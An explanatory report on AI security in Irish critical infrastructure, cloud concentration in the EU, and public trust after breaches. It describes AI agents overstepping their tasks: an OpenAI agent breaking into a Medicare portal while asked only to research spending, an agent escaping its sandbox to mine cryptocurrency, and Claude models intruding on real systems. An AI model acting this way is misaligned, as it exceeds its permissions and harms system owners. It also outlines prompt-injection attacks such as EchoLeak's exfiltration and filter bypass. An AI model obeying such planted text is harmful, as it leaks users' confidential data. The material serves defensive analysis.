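# Securing AI in National Infrastructure and the Concentration of Data Centres Serving a Single Market

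## AI in essential services, the cloud beneath it, and Ireland's role in Europe

Critical infrastructure is the assets and systems whose loss would seriously harm health, safety, security or the economy, such as power grids, water works, hospitals and payment networks. The electricity, drinking water, care and payments they provide are essential services. The organisations that run this infrastructure increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, spot faults or advise staff. Much of that AI runs on rented computers in data centres owned by a few multinational companies, and Ireland hosts a large share of the data centres that serve the European Union. A fault or an attack there can affect hospitals and utilities in other countries.

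Ireland's Office of Emergency Planning uses a similar definition. It considers an asset or system critical if it is "essential for the maintenance of vital societal functions" and its disruption would have a significant impact in the state. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the state body that handles serious cyber incidents, uses this definition in its *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* to identify seven critical sectors: energy, water, health, transport, banking, public administration and digital. The digital sector includes the cloud providers and data centres, and the other six sectors all depend on it.

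### From the river to the tap

Suppose a water works draws from a river and uses an AI system to advise on chemical dosing. Each part of this invented example is ordinary. River water carries clay, algae and microbes too fine to settle on their own, so the works adds a coagulant, commonly aluminium sulphate, to make them clump together so that they sink or get caught in a filter. Chlorine then kills most of the remaining microbes. The right dose of coagulant changes with the weather. If the works adds too little after heavy rain, the particles left in the water can shield microbes from the chlorine. Adding too much wastes money and can leave aluminium in the water.

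The chain starts with sensors at the intake, which measure flow, acidity and turbidity (cloudiness). A programmable logic controller, a small rugged computer, collects the readings and drives the dosing pumps. Both are operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical equipment. Engineers originally designed OT for uptime and safety, and much of it is old. The NCSC warns that connecting it to ordinary networks leaves it more open to attack than modern office systems.

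The readings go to a data store, which keeps years of measurements alongside the doses operators chose and the laboratory results that followed. A model, a program that has learned patterns from that history, takes the newest values from the store and returns a recommendation, such as raising the coagulant from 30 to 38 milligrams per litre. Engineers will also train next year's version on the stored data, so a false record can distort both today's recommendations and the future model.

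The store and the model both run in the cloud, on machines that the utility rents from a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run cloud computing on a global scale. The utility picks a cloud region, a group of data centres in one area offered as a single location. A region usually contains several availability zones. Each zone is one or more data centres, built so that a local fault, such as a fire or a failed transformer, should not stop the other zones. The provider creates, configures and directs its customers' machines through a layer of software called the control plane. Separate zones help when a fault is confined to one building, but much less when it is in software that all the zones share.

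Back at the works, an operator sees the recommendation on a screen and accepts, changes or rejects it. The pump runs as the operator has set it, and the water reaches a kitchen tap some hours later.

Security specialists usually expect three properties of every link in such a chain. Confidentiality means that only authorised people and programs can read the information, integrity means that nobody has improperly altered it, and availability means that it is there when someone needs it. The NCSC's *National Cyber Security Strategy 2019-2024* adds authenticity, which here would be proof that a reading comes from the sensor it is attributed to.

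| Link | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Outsiders cannot read the measurements or map the equipment | The reading matches the water | Readings arrive without gaps |
| Data store | Only authorised staff and programs can read the history | Nobody has altered past readings or doses | The model can fetch the latest values |
| Model | Outsiders cannot copy it or extract the data it learned from | The model in use is the one the works tested | A recommendation arrives in time to act on it |
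| Cloud region | Other customers cannot see into the utility's machines | The machines run the software the utility installed | Power, network and machines keep working |
| Operator | Nobody else can use the operator's login | The screen shows the model's real output, and the pump obeys the operator | The operator can still see and run the plant |
| Tap | Household meter readings stay private | The water is fit to drink | Water flows |

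For the water works, integrity matters more than confidentiality or availability. A cloud outage is visible, and the operator can respond by holding the last dose, or by stirring samples with different amounts of coagulant to see which one clears, if somebody on the shift still knows how. Treated water in the reservoirs keeps the supply going for a few hours. But a false turbidity reading can look exactly like a true one. The NCSC's scenarios for AI in Ireland include a similar case, in which an attacker manipulates AI-controlled sensors in a treatment plant and the plant miscalculates its treatment levels.

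That scenario is hypothetical, but Irish water equipment has already been attacked. In November 2023 a state-aligned group broke into Israeli-made controllers at Irish water facilities and defaced them with political notices. Up to 160 households on one private scheme in the west of Ireland lost water for as long as 48 hours. According to the NCSC, the attack was indiscriminate, and the group targeted a make of controller wherever it was installed. The case involved no AI, but it shows that a small rural scheme can be attacked because of the brand of a component.

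### Safe, secure and assured

The dosing system can fail without an attacker. If its training data include no flood as bad as this winter's, the model may recommend a poor dose even when its readings are accurate. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's *AI – Here for Good* (2021), Ireland's first national AI strategy, calls a system safe if it is "performing as intended" and secure if it is "resistant to being compromised by unauthorised parties". By these definitions, the model that misjudges a flood is unsafe. A model that doses well until someone tampers with the turbidity signal was insecure all along, and becomes unsafe when the tampering occurs.

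This use of "safe" is narrower than the everyday one. A system can perform exactly as its designers intended and still do harm if they intended the wrong thing, such as minimising the cost of chemicals with too little weight on water quality. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. More flood data would help with the first failure but not with the tampering.

Assurance is the work of producing evidence to justify confidence that a system is secure enough for a stated use. For the dosing system, the evidence might include the results of deliberately feeding it false readings, a drill in which staff run the plant by hand, and audit reports from the cloud provider, whose buildings the utility cannot inspect itself. Because the evidence applies to a stated use, evidence gathered while an operator checks every recommendation does not carry over to a version that controls the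 pump directly.

### One market, and risk that spreads

The European Union's single market allows goods, services, people and capital to move freely between all member states. Cloud computing is a service, so a company established in Ireland may sell it in Poland or Portugal without building anything there. Two laws also remove most barriers to moving the data. The General Data Protection Regulation forbids member states to restrict the flow of personal data within the Union on data-protection grounds, since the same protections apply everywhere. A 2018 regulation bars them from requiring that non-personal data stay within their borders, except where public security justifies it.

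Network delays are also short enough to allow this. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a straight cable from Warsaw to Dublin, some 1,800 kilometres, would carry a request in about nine milliseconds. Real routes are longer, but the delay is still too short to matter for a dosing recommendation or a patient's record. A provider can therefore serve customers across the Union from a few very large sites instead of 27 national ones, but a failure at one site can then affect customers in many countries.

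This kind of exposure is called systemic cyber risk. The NCSC uses the World Economic Forum's definition, which is the risk that a cyber event in one component of a network of essential systems will seriously delay or interrupt services, or stop them altogether. The effects must also cascade into logically or geographically related components and significantly harm public health or safety, economic security or national security. The 2023 attack that left 160 households without water does not meet this definition on the facts the NCSC gives, because the loss of water did not cascade.

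The definition covers "other adverse event(s)" as well as attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals postponed procedures. In the Irish strategy's terms this was a safety failure, but it had the same practical effect as a large security failure.

Dependence on a shared cloud changes the risk to the water sector. Between 2022 and 2025, the NCSC raised the likelihood of a successful attack from "unlikely" to "real possibility" but kept the impact at moderate, because Ireland draws its water from many scattered sources and treats it in different ways. This reasoning is sound as long as treatment works fail independently. If fifty of them took dosing advice from one model in one cloud region, a single fault could affect all fifty, however scattered their sources.

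### Irish policy from 2019 to 2026

Irish policy on cyber security began before Irish policy on AI, in a different department, and the two were not connected for several years. The NCSC's strategy of December 2019 said that Ireland held a large proportion of Europe's data (more than 30%, by some industry estimates) and that many of its data centres no longer just stored data but ran "live operational software environments". An outage at one of them could have "immediate disruptive effects on infrastructure or business across the EU or globally". The strategy concluded that anything supporting the data centres, public or private, also carries a higher security and economic risk. Its executive summary mentions AI only as part of a coming wave of technology, alongside 5G networks and the Internet of Things.

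The AI strategy followed in July 2021, two months after a ransomware attack crippled the computers of the Health Service Executive, which runs Ireland's public health care. In it, the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment distinguished safety from security and tied security to public trust, especially where AI helps to run essential services such as health care and transport. It expected AI to give attackers more points of entry and criminals a new tool. The section just before the one on cyber security describes the cloud as an "enabler" of AI. The cyber security section does not mention data centres, so the 2019 warning and the 2021 concern remained unconnected, in separate documents.

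The two subjects came closer together in late 2024, when the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment updated its strategy. *AI – Here for Good: Refresh 2024* (2024) called data centres "a critical part of the infrastructure required for AI" and gave the NCSC the task of assessing the cyber security risks of greater AI use, including the exploitation of weaknesses in infrastructure and the loss of sensitive data, and proposing ways to reduce them. Its passage on data centres, though, is about electricity and climate targets. The NCSC's national assessment a year later covered the two subjects in separate chapters, with attacks on AI models under evolving technology and over-reliance on a single supplier under supply chains.

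On 18 February 2026 the government replaced its AI strategy with a broader one containing 90 deliverables, as the Department of the Taoiseach (the prime minister's office) announced in *Government Publishes new Digital & AI Strategy* (2026). The Government of Ireland's *National Digital and AI Strategy 2030* describes secure cloud infrastructure and available computing power as "critical dependencies" for the country's competitiveness. It adds commitments to build cyber security and resilience testing into all major infrastructure programmes and to produce, within the year, a National AI Cyber Risk Assessment, new guidance for public bodies and a new Cyber Security Strategy.

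The same strategy would further concentrate data centres in Ireland, which the 2019 document raised as a concern. The Government of Ireland considers the country well placed to lead in hosting AI inference, which means running trained models for users, as the cloud region does for the water works. It also backs a plan to steer very large electricity users, including data centres, towards "a limited number of key locations". There are good reasons for this, chiefly energy planning. But the strategy's section on data centres covers power supply and investment, and does not address how an outage in Ireland would affect the rest of the Union.

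Delivery has been uneven. The NCSC published the AI risk assessment and the guidance on 30 June 2026, but both concern public bodies' use of AI (Cork Safety Alerts, *New NCSC Guidelines to Help Secure AI Adoption in Public Service*, 2026). The Cyber Security Strategy was still a draft in July. It describes the threats facing Ireland as "disproportionate" because so many data and technology companies have their European headquarters there (O'Keeffe, *Draft cyber defence plan says Ireland is vulnerable to hostile groups*, 2026). A separate National Security Strategy, for which officials were already studying the threats from AI in 2021, has been due since the end of that year. In November 2026 the Taoiseach, Micheál Martin, expected it in the "coming months" (O'Keeffe, *Micheál Martin promises long-delayed National Security Strategy will tackle cyber threats*, 2026).

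## How security affects public trust in AI

Governments often assume that security affects public trust in AI, and Ireland's first AI strategy linked the two. They expect people to accept AI in hospitals and transport while it is secure, and to turn against it after a serious breach. *Cybersecurity in the Healthcare Sector*, published by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, states as fact that attacks on health records "undermine public confidence in state institutions". This is plausible, but there is less evidence for it than such statements imply, and very little of that evidence concerns AI.

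### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a system, and trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that reliance. A patient who lets a hospital keep scans on its computers trusts the hospital, but whether the hospital is trustworthy depends on things the patient cannot see, such as the age of the software on the server. People may refuse a well-defended system because they read about a breach elsewhere, or rely on a badly defended one for years because nothing has gone wrong yet.

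In 2020 Irish patients were relying on a badly defended health IT system. Between October and December that year, the Health Information and Quality Authority, the state's health watchdog, surveyed more than 1,300 people. Only 3% said they were concerned about the security of their digital health record, according to Silicon Republic's *Only 3pc of Ireland was worried about healthcare data security* (2021). Yet in 2018 internal auditors had found servers in the national medical imaging system running Windows Server 2003, which its supplier had stopped supporting in 2015, according to *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), the Comptroller and Auditor General's report on the ransomware attack that followed in May 2021.

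The attack hit the Health Service Executive (HSE). *Understanding Trust and the HSE* (HSE, 2021) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who advises institutions that want to restore trust to be trustworthy and then provide good evidence of it. A government that wanted only to be trusted could try to win trust through advertising without being trustworthy. Even if its system were excellent, the public might have no reason to trust it without evidence.

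### From an incident to lost confidence

The claim that security incidents reduce public trust in AI involves four steps, any of which can fail: an incident harms a service, people learn of it, they become less confident in the service and the state behind it, and they stop using the technology or stop permitting it.

Harm is the easiest to establish. Cyber attacks on health care can delay diagnoses or interrupt treatment, and SWP cites a database that records 351 significant attacks worldwide between 2022 and 2025. But some breaches cause no disruption that a patient or customer would notice.

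Fewer people learn of an attack than officials might expect. In September 2020 ransomware encrypted thirty servers at Düsseldorf University Hospital and cut staff off from patient data. Miguel Alberto Gomez and Ryan Shandler, who summarise their work in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Conflict and the Erosion of Trust*, surveyed 707 residents of the surrounding state, North Rhine-Westphalia, within about two weeks of the peak in news coverage. About 58% picked the attack when asked which of several events had recently happened in Düsseldorf, including invented ones such as a fire at the city library.

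The researchers also tested whether knowing about the attack lowered confidence. Respondents rated from 1 to 6 how confident they were that the German government and security agencies could prevent future cyber attacks. The researchers could not randomly assign who heard the news, so they matched people who knew of the attack with similar people who did not, which left 595 respondents. Those who knew were 0.2 points less confident, a small effect with a confidence interval (about 0.02 to 0.37) that only just excludes zero.

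The effect is also narrower than a loss of trust in government. *False failures, real distrust*, a study of faked infrastructure failures, defines that trust as confidence that the government's policies will do "what is right and fair". A person can doubt that the police will stop hackers and still trust the government in this wider sense.

Gomez and Shandler explain the fall in confidence by anger, which makes people rally behind the government, and dread, which makes them doubt that it can protect them. Their figures do not support this explanation well. Knowing of the attack raised anger by 0.49 points, and each point of anger raised confidence by 0.135, a gain of about 0.07. Knowing of the attack also raised dread by 0.16 points, and each point of dread lowered confidence by 0.37, a loss of about 0.06. These effects nearly cancel, so almost all of the 0.2-point fall must have some other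 cause.

The popular summary makes a much stronger claim, describing a "sharp and enduring" loss of trust, with 83% of respondents reporting some reduction and 32% a near-total loss of confidence. A single survey cannot show that an effect endured, and a gap of a fifth of a point between informed and uninformed respondents is hard to reconcile with a third of respondents losing nearly all confidence. Many of them may have had little confidence to begin with. In an Italian survey that Bocconi University describes, only 4.3% of people were strongly confident that their government could defend against politically motivated cyber attacks. Supporters of the governing party were the most confident, so such questions partly measure party loyalty.

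Controlled experiments are better evidence of cause, because the researchers choose who sees the news. *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* (Shandler, Dor and Canetti, 2022) describes dozens of experiments with about 10,000 people in the United States, England, Israel and Germany, and concludes that cyber attacks lower trust in government. In an experiment that Georgia Tech describes, American voters who saw reports of cyber attacks after an election became more suspicious of the result, even when the attack was on a utility and had nothing to do with voting. This spillover matters for AI in essential services because it suggests that a breach at a power company could also reduce trust in a hospital. It is less clear how long such reactions last outside an experiment.

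None of this research was about AI. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, ran one of the largest surveys of trust in AI in late 2024 and early 2025, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 46% were willing to trust AI systems, and people rated the systems' technical ability above their safety and security. So doubts about security are common, but the survey does not show whether security incidents caused them or whether people who are uneasy about AI in general rate it lower on every question.

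### Whether people stop using the technology

*Personal control of privacy and data* reports that after the 2007 cyber attacks on Estonia, officials there agreed that citizens who could not trust the data in government systems would eventually stop using those systems. This belief shaped policy, but it was not a measurement of how citizens behaved.

Few people can give up hospitals or tap water, but those who distrust the use of AI in essential services can withhold consent for the use of their records, support stricter laws, sue, or object to a new data centre. *Building public trust and confidence in secondary use of health data*, which reviews Irish and British research, reports that willingness to share health data was closely associated with trust in whoever held the data and in their ability to keep it safe. This association between attitudes does not show whether a breach would change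 either of them.

### The attack on Ireland's health service

On 18 March 2021 attackers infected a single HSE workstation. They reached the servers on 7 May, spread to systems in seven hospitals over the next few days, and on 14 May ran Conti, a ransomware program whose operators copy files before encrypting them. The HSE had more than 70,000 devices at about 4,000 locations. To stop the spread it shut down its entire network, which also cut staff off from systems the attackers had never touched.

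The news site The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals cancelled services. Radiotherapy stopped at five centres, and the HSE arranged urgent treatment in private hospitals. Doctors could still take X-rays, but could not look up old ones or share new ones across the network. Staff went back to paper. The attackers demanded almost $20 million. The HSE did not pay, but a week later the attackers posted a link to a working decryption tool. Even with the tool, the HSE needed until 21 September, 130 days after the encryption, to recover all its servers and 99% of its applications, and some data was permanently lost.

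The HSE spent €51 million responding to the attack in 2021. The Comptroller and Auditor General points out that this excludes spending by the voluntary hospitals, which are separate legal bodies, and the time of HSE staff. The HSE first estimated that the security improvements that followed would cost almost €657 million over seven years.

The HSE commissioned the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to write an independent review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE*. PwC found that the HSE's systems were frail and had grown over time without being designed for security. No single person was responsible for cyber security, and the HSE had no documented plan for recovering from a large ransomware attack. The day before the attackers encrypted the systems, the HSE's antivirus provider had emailed the HSE's security team about threats that nobody had dealt with.

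The Department of Health and Beaumont Hospital did better than the HSE against the same attackers. Their networks were linked to the HSE's, which helped the attackers get into both, but monitoring detected the intrusion and each organisation blocked the ransomware before it could encrypt much. The Department had put its monitoring contract out to tender at €61,000 for three years. Patients had no way to tell which of these organisations were more trustworthy.

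It is hard to say how much trust the HSE lost because of the cyber attack. It surveyed a representative sample of 2,000 people in September 2021, while the last systems were coming back. Almost half had high trust in its staff, and over 85% had high or medium trust. The 832 people who scored their trust at six out of ten or lower mostly blamed waiting lists and slow responses, followed by bad past experiences, staffing and poor value for money. The HSE thought it had lost trust over failures in cervical screening and gained some through its response to Covid-19, but its report does not mention the cyber attack.

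This is evidence against a large, direct effect, but it does not rule one out. None of the 25 statements about the HSE that people rated was about keeping data safe, and there was no earlier survey to compare with. The attack may also have affected trust indirectly by lengthening waiting lists. Both the attack and the pandemic forced hospitals to cancel appointments, and the state auditor could not separate their effects. Patients who blamed the HSE for a long wait might unknowingly have been blaming it for a result of the attack.

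Later evidence does not settle the matter. *Trust in The Republic* (Srivastava, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) found that confidence in government platforms strongly predicted trust in health care organisations, and that 68.9% of respondents wanted stricter data protection laws. But the study had only 106 respondents, all questioned after the attack, so it has no earlier answers for comparison. HIQA published *Public welcomes move to electronic health system* after the attack, but its findings come from the survey of late 2020, so they cannot show whether support for digital records survived.

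How people acted after the theft is a little clearer. In August 2022, fifteen months later, the HSE had still not told the people whose data the attackers took. It eventually wrote to 90,936 of them. By November 2025 there were about 620 legal proceedings, fewer than one for every hundred letters. The broadcaster RTÉ reported that the HSE would offer each claimant €750 plus €650 towards legal costs.

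### The Medicare portal breach

The Australian case is nearly the reverse, with little visible harm and a strong political reaction. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that can take actions such as browsing the web and running code on its own, broke into a website belonging to Services Australia. The agency runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to the national auditor, ANAO.

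Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way to make the Medicare statistics portal's server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

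OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office did not hear of it until nine days after the email.

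The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public in a speech at the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also be affected, and that Albanese had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

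Those ministerial decisions do not measure what Australians think. They do show ministers tightening permission for a technology after a breach that, as far as anyone knows, exposed no patient's records. Much of the complaint was about the delay. OpenAI already had a poor record on this. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that earlier in September the company had not confirmed that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site until after Reuters broke the story. The government's own delay was shorter, but the emails show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

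### Objections to the link between security and trust

Security is only one reason to trust a system. A diagnostic model that nobody can tamper with may still be wrong more often for one group of patients, and those patients should not rely on it. People also care about fairness and about whether anyone answers for mistakes. In the HSE's research, much of the distrust was about honesty and owning up when things go wrong. Security does not by itself make a system accurate, fair or accountable, though these qualities depend on it. An attacker who alters a model's inputs makes an accurate model inaccurate, and one who deletes its logs makes it hard to hold anybody to account.

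Keeping quiet about an attack is a risky way to protect public trust, even if disclosure would lower confidence, because secrets get out. A randomised trial on vaccine announcements, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, gives some idea of how much trust can be lost. Some 330 people read a government announcement that was either certain or open about what was unknown, and at first both groups trusted the speaker equally. After they read conflicting information, those who had seen the certain version trusted the speaker less, by about a third of a standard deviation. The trial concerned vaccines rather than data breaches, but it supports wording like Albanese's. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported him saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage".

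Gomez and Shandler also recommend openness, because the people who knew most about the Düsseldorf attack felt less dread. This finding may not apply to other attacks. The study did not randomly assign knowledge of the attack, and the researchers think the details reassured people by showing that the attack was limited. The details of the HSE attack were not reassuring, so an honest account of them should have lowered trust, at least until the HSE had fixed its systems.

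People can also trust a secure system too much. If the operator at the water works knows that nobody can tamper with the dosing model, the operator may stop checking its advice, but even a secure model can misjudge a flood. The operator needs to know which conditions the works has tested the model in, and to keep checking its advice in any others. The public can be too trusting as well. HIQA found in 2020 that 3% of people were worried about their health records. The public's view would have been more accurate if 30% had been worried.

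## How AI systems in essential services are attacked

To make an AI system misbehave, an attacker has to control something it depends on, such as the records it learned from, the software it runs on, the readings and text it receives, or the accounts it can use. The water works with the AI dosing adviser depends on all of these, and each needs its own defence. NCSC Ireland's *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which covers public bodies, describes most of these attacks and illustrates them with invented scenarios and real cases.

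### Poisoned data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data an AI system learns from or relies on. The attacker needs write access to the data store, or control of something that feeds it, such as a sensor. Suppose the works has records of 200 hours of heavy rain in which operators chose a coagulant dose of 38 milligrams per litre, and somebody changes 60 of those entries to 28. A model that recommends the average dose from similar past hours will suggest 35 instead of 38 in the next storm (140 × 38 plus 60 × 28, divided by 200). Real models are more complicated, but they have the same weakness. Every live reading is correct, the model runs as its engineers built it, and 35 does not look wrong to an operator. The works adds too little coagulant in every storm until someone restores the records and retrains the model.

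The attacker may be an insider. In one of NCSC Ireland's invented scenarios, a disgruntled employee of a grid operator alters past consumption figures, so the AI forecasts demand badly and some areas run short of power while others overload. Its real example is much milder. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users flooded it with abuse, and within 24 hours it was posting abuse itself and Microsoft took it offline. Far fewer people can write to a utility's data store than could write to Tay, which makes poisoning harder for outsiders but does little to stop an employee.

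NCSC Ireland recommends validating data and monitoring it for changes. At the water works, staff could keep a read-only copy of the records and check the store against it. They could also test each new version of the model on past storms before it replaces the old one. That test would expose the drop from 38 to 35, unless the attacker had also altered the test data.

### Compromised software and suppliers

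Most utilities build their AI systems from components they download, such as a ready-made model, open-source libraries and a tool to connect them. An attacker who controls one of these components, or finds a flaw in it, can attack everyone who installs it. An attacker with access to a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can overwrite them to change its predictions. A corrupted library gives the attacker more control because it lets them run programs on the utility's servers. In 2025 the state-aligned Lazarus Group published malicious packages in two public software libraries and, posing as recruiters, gave developers coding tasks that required the packages.

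In April 2025 the security company CrowdStrike saw several groups exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a widely used open-source tool for building AI agents. The flaw let anyone on the internet take over a vulnerable Langflow server without logging in. According to the NCSC, the groups used it to steal login details, install malware and keep their access.

Another Langflow flaw came to light in March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reported that attackers were trying it within 20 hours of its disclosure, on decoy servers that the security company Sysdig runs. The US cyber security agency, CISA, gave federal bodies until 8 April to install the fix, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw* (2026). That was three weeks after the first attempts. (NCSC Ireland dates its Langflow case to January 2025, but its reference leads to the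 2026 flaw.)

Both Langflow flaws were ordinary software bugs in an AI product. This seems to be typical. In an interview with Powell for BCS, the British computing institute, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that most recent "AI supply chain attacks" had been traditional software compromises. The official, identified only as Kate, thinks attackers are taking advantage of enthusiasm for AI and careless security.

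The defences are therefore familiar too. A utility can keep a list of every component and its version, install fixes within hours when attackers are already using a flaw, and keep tools like Langflow off the open internet. It can also check digital signatures, which show that a file came from its maker unaltered. Signatures don't protect against bugs the maker wrote or attackers who are already inside the maker's systems.

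### Manipulated inputs

An attacker can also deceive a model while it is in use, without altering the model or its records. In 2018 researchers led by Kevin Eykholt showed that a few black and white stickers could make an image-recognition model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, even though a person would still have recognised it as a stop sign.

At the water works, the attacker would need control of the turbidity sensor or the signal it sends. If the river turns brown but the model receives the value for clear water, it calculates correctly from that false value and recommends a low dose. Unlike the effect of poisoning, this effect ends when the false signal stops, unless the works stores the false readings and trains next year's model on them.

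The best defences here are outside the model. A second sensor on a separate connection gives the operator another reading to compare, though two sensors of the same make may share a flaw. Software can flag combinations of readings that are physically implausible, such as a river in flood with perfectly clear water. Engineers can also program the dosing controller to refuse any dose outside a fixed range, whatever the model recommends. The range has to be wide enough for real storms, so it prevents the worst doses but lets smaller errors through.

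### Prompt injection

Dosing models work with numbers, but much of the AI that public bodies are now buying is large language models, which read and write text. Prompt injection means putting instructions in text that such a model reads, so that it acts for the attacker. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the model, as a Stanford student did to make Microsoft's Bing Chat reveal its hidden operating rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in an email, file or web page that the model later reads for someone else. Indirect injection is the more serious threat to an organisation because the attacker does not need an account there.

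The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their email and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the email carried instructions worded like ordinary business text. When the employee asked Copilot a question and it retrieved that email along with internal documents, it followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, without the employee clicking on anything, and the request carried the details to the attacker's server.

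Microsoft had defences against each stage of the attack, including a detector for suspicious instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of approved websites for images. The researchers got past all of them, evading the approved list by sending the request through a Microsoft service that was on it. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on 11 June. The NCSC dates the fix to June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It worked against a real product, but no victims are known.

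ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's research assistant that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. A hidden instruction in an email could make the assistant look for sensitive messages in the user's inbox and send their contents to the attacker. The assistant sent the request from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no sign of it on its own network.

By 2026 criminals were using prompt injection against real victims. Anthropic's report on misuse of its Claude models, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a Russian-speaking group that had previously broken into hotel booking platforms. The group planted instructions in material read by an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then disclosed the vendor's passwords and its access keys for several AI services. The group used the stolen keys to run further attacks and tried similar techniques on about thirty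 AI companies in four days. None of the victims described was a utility, but utilities buy from AI vendors.

No one has a complete fix for prompt injection. Programmers can stop SQL injection, an older attack that resembles it, by separating commands from data in what they send to a database. A language model, however, receives everything as one stretch of text. Kate told Powell that the weakness is hard to eliminate because it comes from the way these models work. Filters catch clumsy attempts, but EchoLeak got past a filter.

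The more dependable approach is to limit what a successful injection can achieve. An assistant that reads suppliers' emails at the water works should not also have access to the plans of the control network or be able to load images or links from outside. These limits make the assistant less useful, since people buy these assistants to search everything at once.

### Stolen data and models

An attacker who can query a model many times may be able to extract private data or copy the model. In model inversion, the attacker uses the model's answers to reconstruct records it was trained on, or to infer facts about the people in them. An attacker could obtain patient details from a hospital's diagnostic model this way. In model extraction, the attacker collects enough questions and answers to train a copy. The maker loses intellectual property, but the greater danger for a water works that uses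 the model is that the attacker could privately test false readings on the copy to find ones that mislead it.

NCSC Ireland suggests strict access controls, limits on the number of queries, less detailed answers and logs of unusual requests. Query limits also stop someone from sending so many requests that the system slows down or fails. To protect the training data, NCSC Ireland recommends differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person. Engineers choose a number ε and add random noise during training so that including a given person's record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and an attacker learns almost nothing about whether that person was in the data. A smaller ε needs more noise, which tends to reduce accuracy most in rare cases, such as floods for a dosing model.

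NCSC Ireland gives no real-world case of inversion or extraction, but it does report simpler thefts. In 2024, attackers exploited flaws in Ray, an open-source framework for running AI on many machines. They copied proprietary data directly from the servers, so they had no need to reconstruct it from a model's answers.

### Agents with too much authority

A language model that only writes text can leak information or give bad advice, but an agent can also act on other systems, because its owner has connected it to them and given it accounts there. NCSC Ireland uses the term "excessive agency" for an agent with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. To misuse such an agent, an attacker needs only a flaw in the platform that runs it or some influence over what it reads. In one invented scenario, a tax office uses agents to sort cases and take follow-up action. A criminal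 compromises the platform, and the agents use the permissions the office gave them to skip fraud checks, pay out refunds and copy taxpayers' data.

Agents can also overstep without an attacker. NCSC Ireland cites developers who reported in 2025 that an agent had broken out of its test environment and begun mining cryptocurrency without being asked. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal had only been told to research medical spending. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises, because a set-up mistake had connected a supposed simulation to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly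 and tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real, though they did not try to hide their actions.

The remedy is to give an agent only the access its task needs, and to enforce the limits in software that the agent cannot change. An agent that advises on dosing, for example, needs to read the turbidity store but does not need an account on the pump controller. Many organisations also require a person to approve each important action. Kate warned Powell that clicking "approve" without understanding the request is no real protection, and an operator who sees two hundred requests in a shift will probably start approving them that way.

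### Shadow AI

All these defences depend on the organisation knowing which AI tools it has. It may not know about shadow AI, which means AI tools that staff use for work without approval. In NCSC Ireland's survey of public bodies, 11 of the 12 respondents were concerned about shadow AI.

Better evidence comes from Australia, where Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed managers at 27 communications, energy and water organisations between December 2025 and April 2026 for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. All but one reported shadow AI, and one manager put it at "close to 80 or 90% of people". Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look up regulations and write code. Several organisations found that employees had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets or regulatory submissions. One upload of code containing personal information was a privacy breach. Nobody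 reported a major incident or staff secretly running agents.

These accounts came from senior managers, who could describe only what they saw. Several admitted that they could not see what people did on their own phones, and some said that administrators could install whatever they liked. The managers reported no secret AI agents, but there may have been some they did not know about. Some of the exposure also came from suppliers, who were switching on AI features in software that the organisation had already approved.

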